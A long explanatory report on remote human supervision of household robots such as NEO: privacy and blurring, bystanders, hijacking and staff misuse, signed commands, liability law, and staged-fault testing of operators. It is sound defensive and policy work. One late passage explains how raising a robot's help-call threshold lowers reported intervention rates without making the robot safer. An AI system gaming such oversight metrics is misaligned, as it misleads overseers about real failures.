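The app will let owners set the hours in which operators may take control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. If access stops at exactly 3 p.m., the operator may lose control of the robot while it is lowering a pot. The time limit should block new tasks but leave the operator enough time to put down whatever the robot is holding.

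Reports differ on what a no-go zone does. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) describes it as a part of the home that the robot will never enter. Ynetnews describes it as a room that the robot may not enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, NEO could still go by itself into a bedroom marked as a no-go zone, and its cameras could still record there.

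A robot kept out of a bedroom can still see into it from the hallway if the door is open. Software could black out the doorway in the video, but the operator would then not see a child leaving the bedroom until the child stepped into the hall. If the robot's arm is one metre from the door and the child walks at 1 m/s, the operator has one second of warning. Even an alert operator's stop command takes at least that long to reach the motors, so blacking out the doorway could leave too little time to stop the arm. Closing the door costs nothing and protects both the room's privacy and the child.

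### Blurring the person the operator must avoid

Accounts of NEO's blurring also differ. Ynetnews reports a promise to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear, while Road to VR reports only that people could be blurred. Whether the system blurs faces or whole people matters for oversight.

An operator can avoid hitting someone without seeing their face, but blurring faces hides some useful signs, such as whether an old man is in pain or a toddler has noticed the robot. Blurring the whole body is much worse, because the operator may not be able to make out a hand reaching towards the gripper or a baby on a patterned rug.

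To blur only some people, the robot has to recognize them, which means storing measurements of their faces. These measurements can be more sensitive than the video. Sony could not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric information, according to TechRadar. Blurring every face avoids this problem because the software has to find faces but not identify them.

A simplified drawing can replace the camera picture, but it shows the operator only what the software recognized. Semantic segmentation produces such a drawing by colouring each part of the image according to what the software identifies it as, such as floor, chair or person. If the software labels a child as part of the sofa, the operator sees a sofa, whereas a child missed by blurring software still appears in the ordinary picture. An operator who is there to catch the robot's mistakes therefore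 needs at least one picture that does not depend on the robot interpreting the scene correctly.

The best evidence on what people prefer comes from two online studies in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In the first, with 62 people, 66% would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with it capturing clear images of private information. For pictures of a face or an identity card, most found 32 by 32 pixels acceptable and 16 by 16 preferable. They also preferred a camera that captures only a low-resolution image, which leaves no sharp original to leak, over software that blurs a sharp image afterwards.

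For the second study, the team drove a robot towards faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. The 149 participants saw still frames from three distances, each at four resolutions, and chose the highest resolution at which the image contained no private information. From more than three metres away, the most common answer was 32 by 32 pixels. At 30 to 45 centimetres, most answers were 16 by 16 or 8 by 8. The odds of choosing a stricter limit were about 7.6 times as high at the closest distance as at the farthest.

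This preference conflicts with what an operator needs, because a gripper's most dangerous work is at close range. At three metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of six metres, while a toddler standing there might be 25 centimetres wide and 85 centimetres tall.

| Image size | Width of one pixel at 3 m | Toddler's size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 384 by 384 | 1.6 cm | 16 wide, 54 tall |
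| 32 by 32 | 19 cm | 1.3 wide, 4.5 tall |
| 16 by 16 | 38 cm | 0.7 wide, 2.3 tall |

At the resolution most people preferred, the toddler appears as about two pixels. A finger between the gripper's jaws, 30 centimetres away, would appear as less than half a pixel. Even at 384 by 384 pixels, the study's sharp reference, the two-millimetre letters on a medicine box would be little more than one pixel tall.

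Huang and colleagues studied robot navigation, which can work with a coarse image. They did not ask people to weigh privacy against an operator's ability to prevent an accident, and participants might have answered differently if they had. Most participants were young adults looking at still images. The study still suggests a way to reduce the conflict between privacy and safety, because an operator rarely has to read passports, credit cards or chats to keep people safe. A robot could obscure documents and screens while leaving people visible, and show fine detail only in a small area around the gripper. When the robot is handling medicine, the operator would see the label but nothing else on the bedside table.

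A computer may still detect private content in images that are too blurred for a person to recognize. Huang and colleagues also gave the images to an AI model trained to detect private content. At close range, the model classified 60% of the 32-by-32 images as still containing recognizable private information. A company that keeps blurred recordings should protect them as carefully as sharp ones.

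### People who did not buy the robot

The customer can weigh the robot's convenience against the loss of privacy, but children, guests, carers and cleaners get little of that convenience, and usually nobody asks for their consent.

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans about social robots, which talk and interact with people at home. All had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five products on sale and said a company was developing it, so that participants would treat it as real. Participants wanted physical privacy controls and clear signs of when the robot was collecting data. For a child's robot, they wanted complete control over the data and expected the robot to ask permission before each use of it.

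Nineteen interviews can show what kinds of worries people have but not how common each one is, and nobody asked these participants about an operator watching live. Bell and colleagues also cite a survey of US adults, 80% of them parents, in which people were more concerned about guests and children, who may not understand the risks. TechRadar asked its followers about robots learning from household data. Of the 870 who replied, 48 were happy to let NEO train in their homes, 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, and 409 were unsure but liked the thought of a housekeeping robot. The respondents were self-selected, and each gave only their own view, though others may share their home.

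A robot can't get a child's permission before its cameras see the child, but it can use the video to avoid the child and then discard the video. Parents should therefore be able to forbid all training recordings in which a child appears. The software needs only to detect that a small person is present, without identifying them. When detection is uncertain, the software should discard the clip.

Guests may be on camera before the host can mention the robot, since Jang and colleagues list opening doors for guests among the things NEO does from the first day. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a host may also have a legal reason to tell guests about the robot. A guest mode should stop recordings but not the operator's live view, because the robot most needs supervision when the home is full of visitors. A host who wants to stop the live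 view too should park the robot.

Carers and domestic workers have less freedom to object, since leaving the room may mean leaving their work unfinished. A carer may be helping someone wash or use the toilet, and that person may have dementia and be unable to consent. The person watching may also be the worker's employer. According to TechRadar, NEO's owner can look through its cameras from the app, and so could use the robot to monitor a nanny. The robot should show when the owner is watching, just as it does for an operator.

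If a guest stops a Tau visit to stay off camera, the host may lose the fee, so guests may feel pressure to accept being filmed. A company could remove that pressure by letting anyone pause the cameras for a few minutes without ending the visit.

### Intruders and misuse by staff

In May 2024, strangers took control of robot vacuums in several US cities, all made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that one family in Minnesota heard racist abuse from the robot's speaker and saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. In Los Angeles, another vacuum chased its owner's dog.

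In September 2025, security researchers disclosed weaknesses in four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then compromise others nearby. The researchers reported no injuries. By February 2026, Fortune had reported that a man had accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums.

An accident on that scale is especially worrying because it suggests that a curious customer can gain as much access as a criminal. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) recorded no actual harm from NEO, but it covered the launch, before customers had received any of the robots. An intruder could do more harm with a humanoid than with a robot vacuum. NEO can carry 25 kg and open doors, so someone who controlled it could injure a resident or let a burglar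 in.

Staff can misuse access they already have. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of videos of women in bedrooms, bathrooms and other private spaces over several months. Ring stopped it only after a co-worker noticed. The company agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case. Ring's cameras were fixed in place, but a robot's operator can also move the camera into another room and open drawers.

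Robots in Life reports that NEO's operators undergo background checks, which 1X's own pages do not confirm. Background checks find past convictions but can't predict what someone will do on a quiet night shift. Random audits are a better deterrent if there are enough of them. If a company reviews 2% of sessions and an operator misuses ten, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

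Reviewing 10% of sessions raises it to 65%. But reviewing video means recording more of it and showing it to another stranger. A company can avoid much of this by first checking the movement logs, which show whether the robot entered a room the chore didn't require, and watching video only when something looks wrong.

### Defending the connection

The robot and the operator's station should each prove their identity with secret keys before exchanging pictures or commands. Every command should carry a digital signature and the time it was sent. The robot rejects any command that lacks a valid signature or is too old, so an intruder cannot forge commands or replay old ones. A modern processor can check a signature in well under a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the 150 ms delay in each direction.

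Household members should be able to stop the robot with the portable button, without passing these checks. A false stop is usually only a nuisance, provided the button triggers a safe stop and doesn't cut the power while the robot is on a staircase.

Operators should have access only to the robot they are helping and only while they are helping it. In the earlier example of four operators sharing 32 robots, permanent access would let a thief with one operator's password look into all 32 homes. If operators instead received access for one session at a time, the thief could look into one home at most, and none between sessions. The same rule should apply to recordings, so that an operator who helped a robot fold someone's laundry on Monday can't watch the video on Friday.

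Limits on speed and force protect against network intruders as well as mistakes, but only if nobody can change them remotely. The motor controllers should reject any attempt to raise these limits over the network. Raising them should require a person in the home to press a button on the robot.

NEO's ears light up blue when a person is controlling it, according to BGR. Blind residents and people behind the robot or in the next room won't see the light, so a spoken announcement at the start and end of each session would reach more people. The robot should also have separate signals for remote control and for recording, because the green stickers on the test Roombas showed that there was a camera but not who would look at the pictures. Wiring the recording light to the camera's power supply would prevent software from switching on the camera without the light.

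The household also needs a log it can read afterwards, because nobody sees a light in an empty home. An entry might say that operator 212 connected at 2:05 p.m. because the robot had dropped a towel, saw the kitchen and hallway, steered for three minutes and made no recording. If an engineer or contractor later watches a saved clip, the log should show that too. The robot should keep its own copy, because a dishonest employee could easily edit a log held only on the company's server. The log also needs protection, because it shows when people are usually out, and a controlling partner could use it to follow someone's movements.

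As a last resort, a physical switch on the robot should cut every radio at once but leave the balance controller running. The robot would then make a safe stop, as it would after any lost connection. Switching off the home's router may not be enough, because NEO can connect by 5G as well as Wi-Fi, according to Jang and colleagues. Camera covers are also reassuring, but residents should close them only after the robot has sat or lain down, because it needs its cameras to walk.

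### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made some of these measures law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, entered into force on December 10, 2024, and applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents |
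| December 11, 2027 | Most other requirements, including secure design and security updates |

Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited weakness or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. If strangers took over home robots in Europe as they did the Ecovacs vacuums in America, the maker would have to report it even if no journalist had found out.

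Under the Act's December 2027 requirements, products must protect against unauthorized access, collect only the data they need, and record security-relevant activity such as access to data. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work, which would probably include the software at NEO's operator stations.

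1X planned to bring NEO to Europe in 2027, according to Ynetnews. Whether the main requirements apply to a robot depends on when that individual unit reaches the market. A NEO delivered in November 2027 might not have to meet them unless 1X later modified it substantially, but an identical one delivered in January 2028 would have to. Before buying, a European customer could ask 1X to commit to meeting the requirements whatever the delivery date.

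The Act deals mainly with weaknesses in products. An operator who has the owner's approval, a valid login and a working video feed could still photograph the screen with a phone. Preventing that depends on how the company supervises its staff and on Europe's data protection law, which treats video of identifiable people as personal data.

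## Deciding who answers for harm

When a remotely supervised robot injures someone, the companies and people behind it can blame one another. Suppose a robot is clearing up a kitchen while a resident wipes the counter beside it. Before carrying a frying pan from the hob to the sink, it asks its remote operator, "Is the pan cool?" The operator sees a pan on an unlit burner and answers "yes". But the video froze 90 seconds ago, and the resident has since lit the burner to heat the empty pan. The robot lifts the pan, turns and burns her forearm with it. Treatment and lost wages cost her $40,000, and a court values her pain and scarring at another $20,000.

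### The possible defendants

| Possible defendant | What it would have to have done wrong |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sold a robot that can't measure a pan's temperature, or that acts on an answer based on an old picture |
| Service company | Trained the operator badly, assigned them too many robots or kept using a display it knew could freeze |
| Operator | Guessed, or ignored a sign that the picture was old |
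| Model supplier | Supplied a policy that swings pans too close to people |
| Network provider | Caused the delay carelessly or broke a promise about its service |
| Owner | Ignored a safety instruction, such as keeping people away while the robot handles pans |

The manufacturer has the most to explain, because the robot could have checked the pan's temperature itself with a sensor. An infrared sensor costs little but reads polished steel as cooler than it is, so a contact sensor in the gripper would be safer. The network provider is the hardest to hold liable, because home internet contracts rarely promise an uninterrupted connection and the provider could not have known that a robot handling a hot pan depended on it.

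One company may fill several of these roles. 1X makes NEO, develops its software and employs the experts who take control of it, so it would have few others to blame. If a cleaning company bought its robots from one firm and hired operators through another, the resident might have to sue all three to find out which was at fault.

### Routes to compensation

To win a negligence claim, the resident must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her injury. American courts sometimes judge whether a defendant fell short with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution and

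B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose old pictures lead to a $60,000 burn once in every 200,000 questions, an expected loss of 30 cents per question. Making an operator who earns $30 an hour wait two seconds for a fresh picture costs less than 2 cents. Juries seldom calculate like this, but a company would struggle to excuse leaving out so cheap a precaution.

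An employer is also liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This matters to the resident because few operators could pay $60,000. A company whose operators are contractors, perhaps in another country, may argue that the rule does not apply to it. Courts look at how much control the company had over the work, and a company that chooses the operator's screen, script and robots has a lot of control. The resident can also sue the company for its own negligence, for example if it gave one operator 11 robots.

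Product liability lets the resident claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, if a defect in the robot caused the burn. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the resident shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. These rules generally cover products and not services, so they suit a purchased NEO better than a Tau visit, where the customer pays for cleaning and never owns the robot.

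A contract claim mainly helps the person who signed the contract. That person can recover the price of a ruined worktop or a useless robot, but a guest with a burned arm has no contract to rely on.

If separate companies share the fault, the resident may not have to collect from each of them. In California, each negligent defendant can owe all of her economic losses but only its own share of the compensation for pain. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the manufacturer and 40% on the service company, she could collect $48,000 from the service company alone, made up of all $40,000 of her economic losses and 40% of the $20,000 for pain. The service company could then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. Any fault of her own would reduce the total.

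### Steering, approving or on call

An operator steering the robot's arm would have noticed the frozen picture within a second or two, because the robot's hand on the screen would have stopped following theirs. Carrying on after that would be careless, and the employer would have to pay. The manufacturer would share the fault if the robot kept obeying a station whose picture had frozen. If there was instead only an ordinary delay of 150 ms each way, the operator might have had no chance to avoid a person's arm that moved into the pan's path. The company would then be at fault for letting anyone steer a hot pan beside a person over that connection.

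In the burn case, the operator only approved an action, and a frozen picture of an unlit burner looks like a live one. If the display showed "90 seconds old" in red, the operator ignored a warning. If it showed no age, almost anyone would have answered "yes", and the fault lies with whoever designed the display. The question was also a poor one, because a pan stays hot for minutes after the burner goes off, and even a live picture might not have shown whether it was cool. As with the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, the person's mistake doesn't excuse the lack of a further check before the machine acted on it.

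An operator who was on call but never contacted by the robot did nothing wrong. The claim would be against the manufacturer for making a robot that picks up pans without checking them. If the robot had requested help, waited for a busy operator and then gone ahead without a reply, the manufacturer would be responsible for the timeout and the service company for its staffing.

These roles can overlap. In its February 2026 letters to driverless-car companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey observed that operating a vehicle directly and giving it specific directives can be hard to tell apart. A home operator who taps the sink on a screen to show where the pan should go has approved a task but also chosen much of the arm's path. In a lawsuit, it matters which part of the movement the operator determined, whatever the company calls the job.

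### Session logs as evidence

The resident saw a robot burn her. She can't know that the operator was looking at an old picture unless the log shows it. Four times would be enough:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The camera captures the picture that stays on the screen | 2:03:10 p.m. |
| The robot sends its question | 2:04:36 |
| The operator answers "yes" | 2:04:40 |
| The pan touches the resident | 2:04:47 |

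The operator took four seconds to answer, which suggests neither haste nor a long queue, but the picture was already 90 seconds old. The log should also record the exact question, the control mode, the software version, any warning on the display and how many other robots were waiting. The clocks on the robot and at the operator's station have to agree. A half-second error doesn't matter here, but it would ruin the evidence in a dispute about a 300-ms delay.

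Video is harder to preserve without giving up privacy. A robot that keeps only the last minute of video, and saves it after a collision or an emergency stop, could lose the evidence of this burn. A pan that brushes an arm may not register as a collision, and the burner went on more than a minute before the burn. The household needs a button that saves the recording, and the robot should keep the last few minutes of video. Timestamps reveal far less than video, so a company can keep them until the deadline for a claim has passed, which is two years for most personal injuries in California.

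Totals are a poor substitute for these entries. Markey's letters cite an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly had to step in about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The operator and Waymo may have counted different things, but nobody can tell without the original records.

### What the 1X pre-order terms limit

1X's pre-order terms, last updated on October 28, 2025, cap the company's total liability, which will "in no circumstances exceed the amount of the deposit". The deposit was $200 when pre-orders opened. The cap covers warranty, contract and tort claims, including negligence, and another clause excludes indirect and consequential losses. Read alone, the cap seems to limit someone with a $60,000 claim for a burn to $200.

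That reading is probably wrong. The terms apply to pre-orders, and limits on claims about a NEO already in the home would more likely appear in the separate Terms of Sale, which anyone who buys or rents the robot must accept. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and 1X acknowledges that some states do not allow such limits. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, a contractual limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. The "you" in the terms is the person who placed the order, so a burned guest never agreed to them.

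The cap's wording also leaves some doubt. It doesn't mention the pre-order, so 1X could try to apply it more widely. The section containing the cap refers to New Jersey law for its limits, while California law governs the terms as a whole. A buyer should check whether the Terms of Sale expressly replace the cap, and whether they cover mistakes by remote operators as well as defects in the robot.

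### European product and machinery law

In the European Union, the rules for the burn case depend partly on when the robot reached the market.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | Deadline for member states to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products reaching the market after that date |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies |
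| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| August 2, 2028 | Its duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply |

The revised directive would help the resident considerably. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as hardware, and for digital services that a product needs to function. The manufacturer can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in 1X's pre-order terms would have no effect on her claim. Its liability also isn't reduced if somebody else, such as an operator from another company, contributed to the injury. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the session log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

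Internet access does not count as part of the product. But according to the directive's preamble, a product may be defective if it fails to stay safe when it loses its connection, which is close to what happened with the pan. It is less clear whether a live operator counts as a "digital service". If so, 1X might have to pay for an expert's mistake without proof of carelessness; otherwise, the resident would have to claim negligence for that mistake. She would also have trouble relying on the directive in a country that missed the deadline, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law adopts it.

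The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine and its working area, and alerts them to danger. The function may let the supervisor only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area. A picture 90 seconds old would not meet this requirement. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

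However, the regulation may not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid that washes dishes and connects by Wi-Fi could arguably be such an appliance, although the legislators probably had conventional appliances such as dishwashers in mind. A robot that a cleaning company brings to each job seems more likely to count as machinery. If the exclusion applies, the manufacturer must still meet the radio rules and the general requirement that consumer products be safe, but neither addresses remote supervisors in detail.

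### Whether Article 14 covers home robots

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A home robot's operator needs similar abilities, but Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

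Household chores are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers fields such as policing, hiring and education. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The full set of duties originally applied to machinery, among other products.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table. They had been due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. It also moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the Act's annex, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly.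 EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace injuries, describes the move as a way to exclude the Act's technical obligations.

So Article 14 will probably not apply to home robots through machinery law, even in 2028. Machinery law may still gain a similar requirement, because the amended text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's deadline is August 2, 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Article 14 could also apply to a robot with Wi-Fi through radio equipment law, which was also on the Act's original list, if the robot's AI is a safety component and needs an outside assessment.

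The omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". Orrick explains that AI used only for convenience or performance no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger people's health still does. Software that chooses the tidiest way to stack plates would not count, while software that decides whether a pan is cool enough to carry past someone probably would. Even where Article 14 applies, it governs design and doesn't itself entitle anyone to compensation, so the resident would use a breach as evidence in a product liability claim.

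### American rules for remote drivers

No US law sets out who may operate a home robot remotely, so the closest model is the rules for driverless cars. When Senator Ed Markey wrote to driverless car companies in February 2026, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, and it also required them to have a driver's licence. No state or federal law explicitly required them to be sober, and it was unresolved who would be liable for a crash involving a drunk operator.

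Markey's March report found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistance staff abroad. These staff make up half of its remote workforce and, according to Axios, work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, since traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and the report doesn't compare the error rates of domestic and overseas staff.

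California has since passed its own law. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) says that from July 1, 2028, a "remote driver", who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The location and licence rules don't apply to a "remote assistant", who gives the car information, advice or new goals. Waymo could therefore keep its staff in the Philippines if they only advise its cars, as it says they do. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Anyone driving a car in California this way would be a remote driver.

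The distinction is convenient for lawyers, but a one-word answer can do as much damage as direct steering, as the burn case shows. The California legislature seems to have recognized this. Its findings in the same law state that people who provide "remote input" must also be in the United States, although the binding rule doesn't require this. The law requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request, except when a wider telecommunications failure beyond their control cuts off the cars.

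Markey promised in March to introduce a federal bill on operators' location, latency and qualifications, but it is unclear whether he has done so. A separate federal proposal, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers commercial vehicles such as trucks. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, it would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States, and the drivers and assistants to hold commercial licences. It passed a House committee by 62 to 2, according to the Office of Congressman Fong. But the full House had not debated or voted on it by early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought the House was unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January.

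### What homes could borrow from Britain and Germany

British law on self-driving cars comes closer to settling the resident's main question of who will pay her. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that an insured car caused while driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales similarly advised the government that victims should receive compensation without proving fault, and that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements made British law enforceable there.

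The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensed operator, a company with legal duties for journeys when nobody in the car is responsible for driving. The government aims to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. A home robot service could have an equivalent, with a single company that answers to the household regardless of who built the robot or employs its operators.

Germany regulates remote driving separately from the remote approval of manoeuvres. Since December 2025, it has allowed people to drive cars remotely in approved areas under a five-year trial. A 2021 law covers autonomous vehicles with a "technical supervisor", who can shut a vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a low-risk state. The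 vehicle's keeper must insure the supervisor and store certain data, including the times of approvals and the connection's latency.

Nearly all of this could apply to home robots. In the burn case, a robot built to the German rule would have had to check the pan and its path past the resident after the operator answered "yes". The log would have shown the delay, and insurance would have covered the operator. British-style insurance would have paid the resident before the companies finished arguing. This insurance would cost more than leaving her to sue, but if one robot in 1,000 caused a $60,000 injury each year, claims would average $60 per robot per year, compared with NEO's subscription price of nearly $6,000 a year.

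There is no equivalent of a driver's licence for operating household robots. Operators need to know about hot oil, medicines and how to work near children, and a company or public examiner could test that knowledge. A rule on where operators work is a crude way to limit latency. The difference in latency between Waymo's American and overseas centres is about a tenth of a second each way, while the picture in the burn case was 90 seconds old. The better reason for such a rule is that a court can more easily question an operator in the same country.

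### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the confusing machines they were using.

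The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits much of this argument. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross its path. Uber had set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, which left Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road alone.

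Vasquez was looking down for much of the time before the crash, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticized Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

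Elish's argument explains why only one person faced a criminal charge after so many failures by Uber, but it doesn't show that Vasquez was blameless. She had a clear windscreen and a working brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. People with real control over a dangerous machine have a duty to those around it, and always excusing them would be unfair to operators who do put their phones away. The research on vigilance makes her lapse more predictable, which increases Uber's responsibility for preventing it, but she still chose to stream a programme at the wheel.

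Safety specialists separate such cases with a substitution test, asking whether a similarly trained person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. With a frozen picture and no warning on the screen, most operators would have called the pan cool, so blaming the one on duty would make them a crumple zone. An operator who saw the red warning and answered anyway deserves some of the blame. The employer deserves more of it if it paid operators per answer or punished them for choosing "can't tell".

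One party can also pay compensation while another is punished. The company can pay the resident in every version of the case and discipline the operator only in the last one. An operator who expects to be fired for a mistake has a reason to hide a near miss. American aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. A home service could make the same promise to an operator who realizes a minute after saying "yes" that the picture was old.

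## Testing the supervision and deciding when to reduce it

A session log helps settle who was at fault after an injury, but a company should find out beforehand whether its operators would prevent one. The most direct way is to cause faults deliberately in a home where nobody can get hurt and observe how the robot, network and operator perform together. The results also help the company decide when it can safely reduce supervision.

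### Staging faults

The company needs a furnished test home, with dummies instead of people and cold water instead of hot. Operators should agree in advance to unannounced tests. An operator who recognizes the test kitchen will watch it more closely, so the company should mix in many uneventful visits and change the furniture often. It should stage some faults 40 minutes into a visit, when attention has had time to decline, and others during the busiest hour.

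*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a proposal from Grid Robotics for evaluating robots directed by AI models, recommends judging success with information that the system under test can't observe. In a test home, a ceiling camera whose feed is hidden from both the robot and the operator would provide this information. The proposal also warns against pausing the test environment while the model chooses an action. In a simulated test called RT-Safe, models had 12.3 times as many collisions on difficult routes when the environment kept running, although they completed about as many tasks. People usually decide faster than those models, but a test would still hide collisions caused by delay if its dummy stood still until the operator had decided.

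For each fault, the company should record whether the operator noticed it, how long they took to respond, whether the response was correct, and whether an onboard protection had already prevented the harm. Without the last entry, an inattentive operator can look competent because the robot stopped itself before hitting the dummy.

A small test could have ten operators each face six faults over several weeks. The pass marks below are suggestions based on the times to harm and tolerable waits worked out earlier.

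| Task | Staged fault | The robot must | The operator must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a counter | A child-sized dummy rolls towards the arm from 3 m away at 1 m/s | Stop before contact, 10 times out of 10 | Stop the arm within 3 s, at least 9 times |
| Folding towels | A rubber hand lies under the towel | Keep the grip below the force limit, 10 times | Open the gripper and check the towel, at least 9 times |
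| Carrying a mug | The video freezes for 10 s | Slow down and stop, 10 times | Send no steering commands until the picture returns, 10 times |
| Fetching medicine | The box has a similar name on it | Ask before handing it over, 10 times | Reject the box or answer "can't tell", 10 times |
| Moving a pan | The operator's station loses power | Put the pan down or hold it level, 10 times | Take over from another station within 5 min, 10 times |
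| Filling a sink | The tap stays on | Send an alert, at least 9 times | Get the tap closed within 2 min, 10 times |

The company should repeat the counter test with the dummy's approach hidden from the robot's person detector, to see what the operator would have done alone. The arm should move slowly enough not to damage anything.

Even if operators caught all 60 faults, the company could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than 5% of faults like these. Catching all ten faults of one kind is much weaker evidence, because operators who miss a quarter of such faults would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Finding out how slow the slowest responses are also takes a large sample. Sixty responses to one kind of fault have a 95% chance of including at least one from the slowest 5% of all such responses, while ten have only a 40% chance. A company that passes this small test plan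 should therefore keep adding tests to it.

The tests should cover whole visits as well as single actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, describes a study in which one picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time by itself. When an AI agent chained such skills into ten longer household tasks in simulation, the robot completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. One major reason was that each skill left the scene in a state that the next skill had not been trained to handle. In a real home, a badly placed towel could likewise make the next chore hazardous.

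### What a low intervention rate means

Companies like to present falling intervention rates as progress. But the number of interventions depends on people as well as on the robot:

interventions = problems × share noticed + unnecessary interventions

Suppose operators intervene nine times in 100 visits, always with good reason. If they notice 90% of problems, the robot had about ten problems and one went uncorrected. If they notice 30%, it had about 30 and 21 went uncorrected. The intervention rate is the same in both cases. When the robot calls for help instead of being watched, the share of problems noticed depends on its failure detector, and raising the detector's threshold for calling can halve the number of calls without improving the robot.

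Dividing the number of real interventions by the share of staged faults that supervisors caught gives a rough estimate of how many real problems occurred. This estimate will probably be too low, because engineers tend to stage faults that are easier to notice than the ones nobody foresaw.

### What a service should publish

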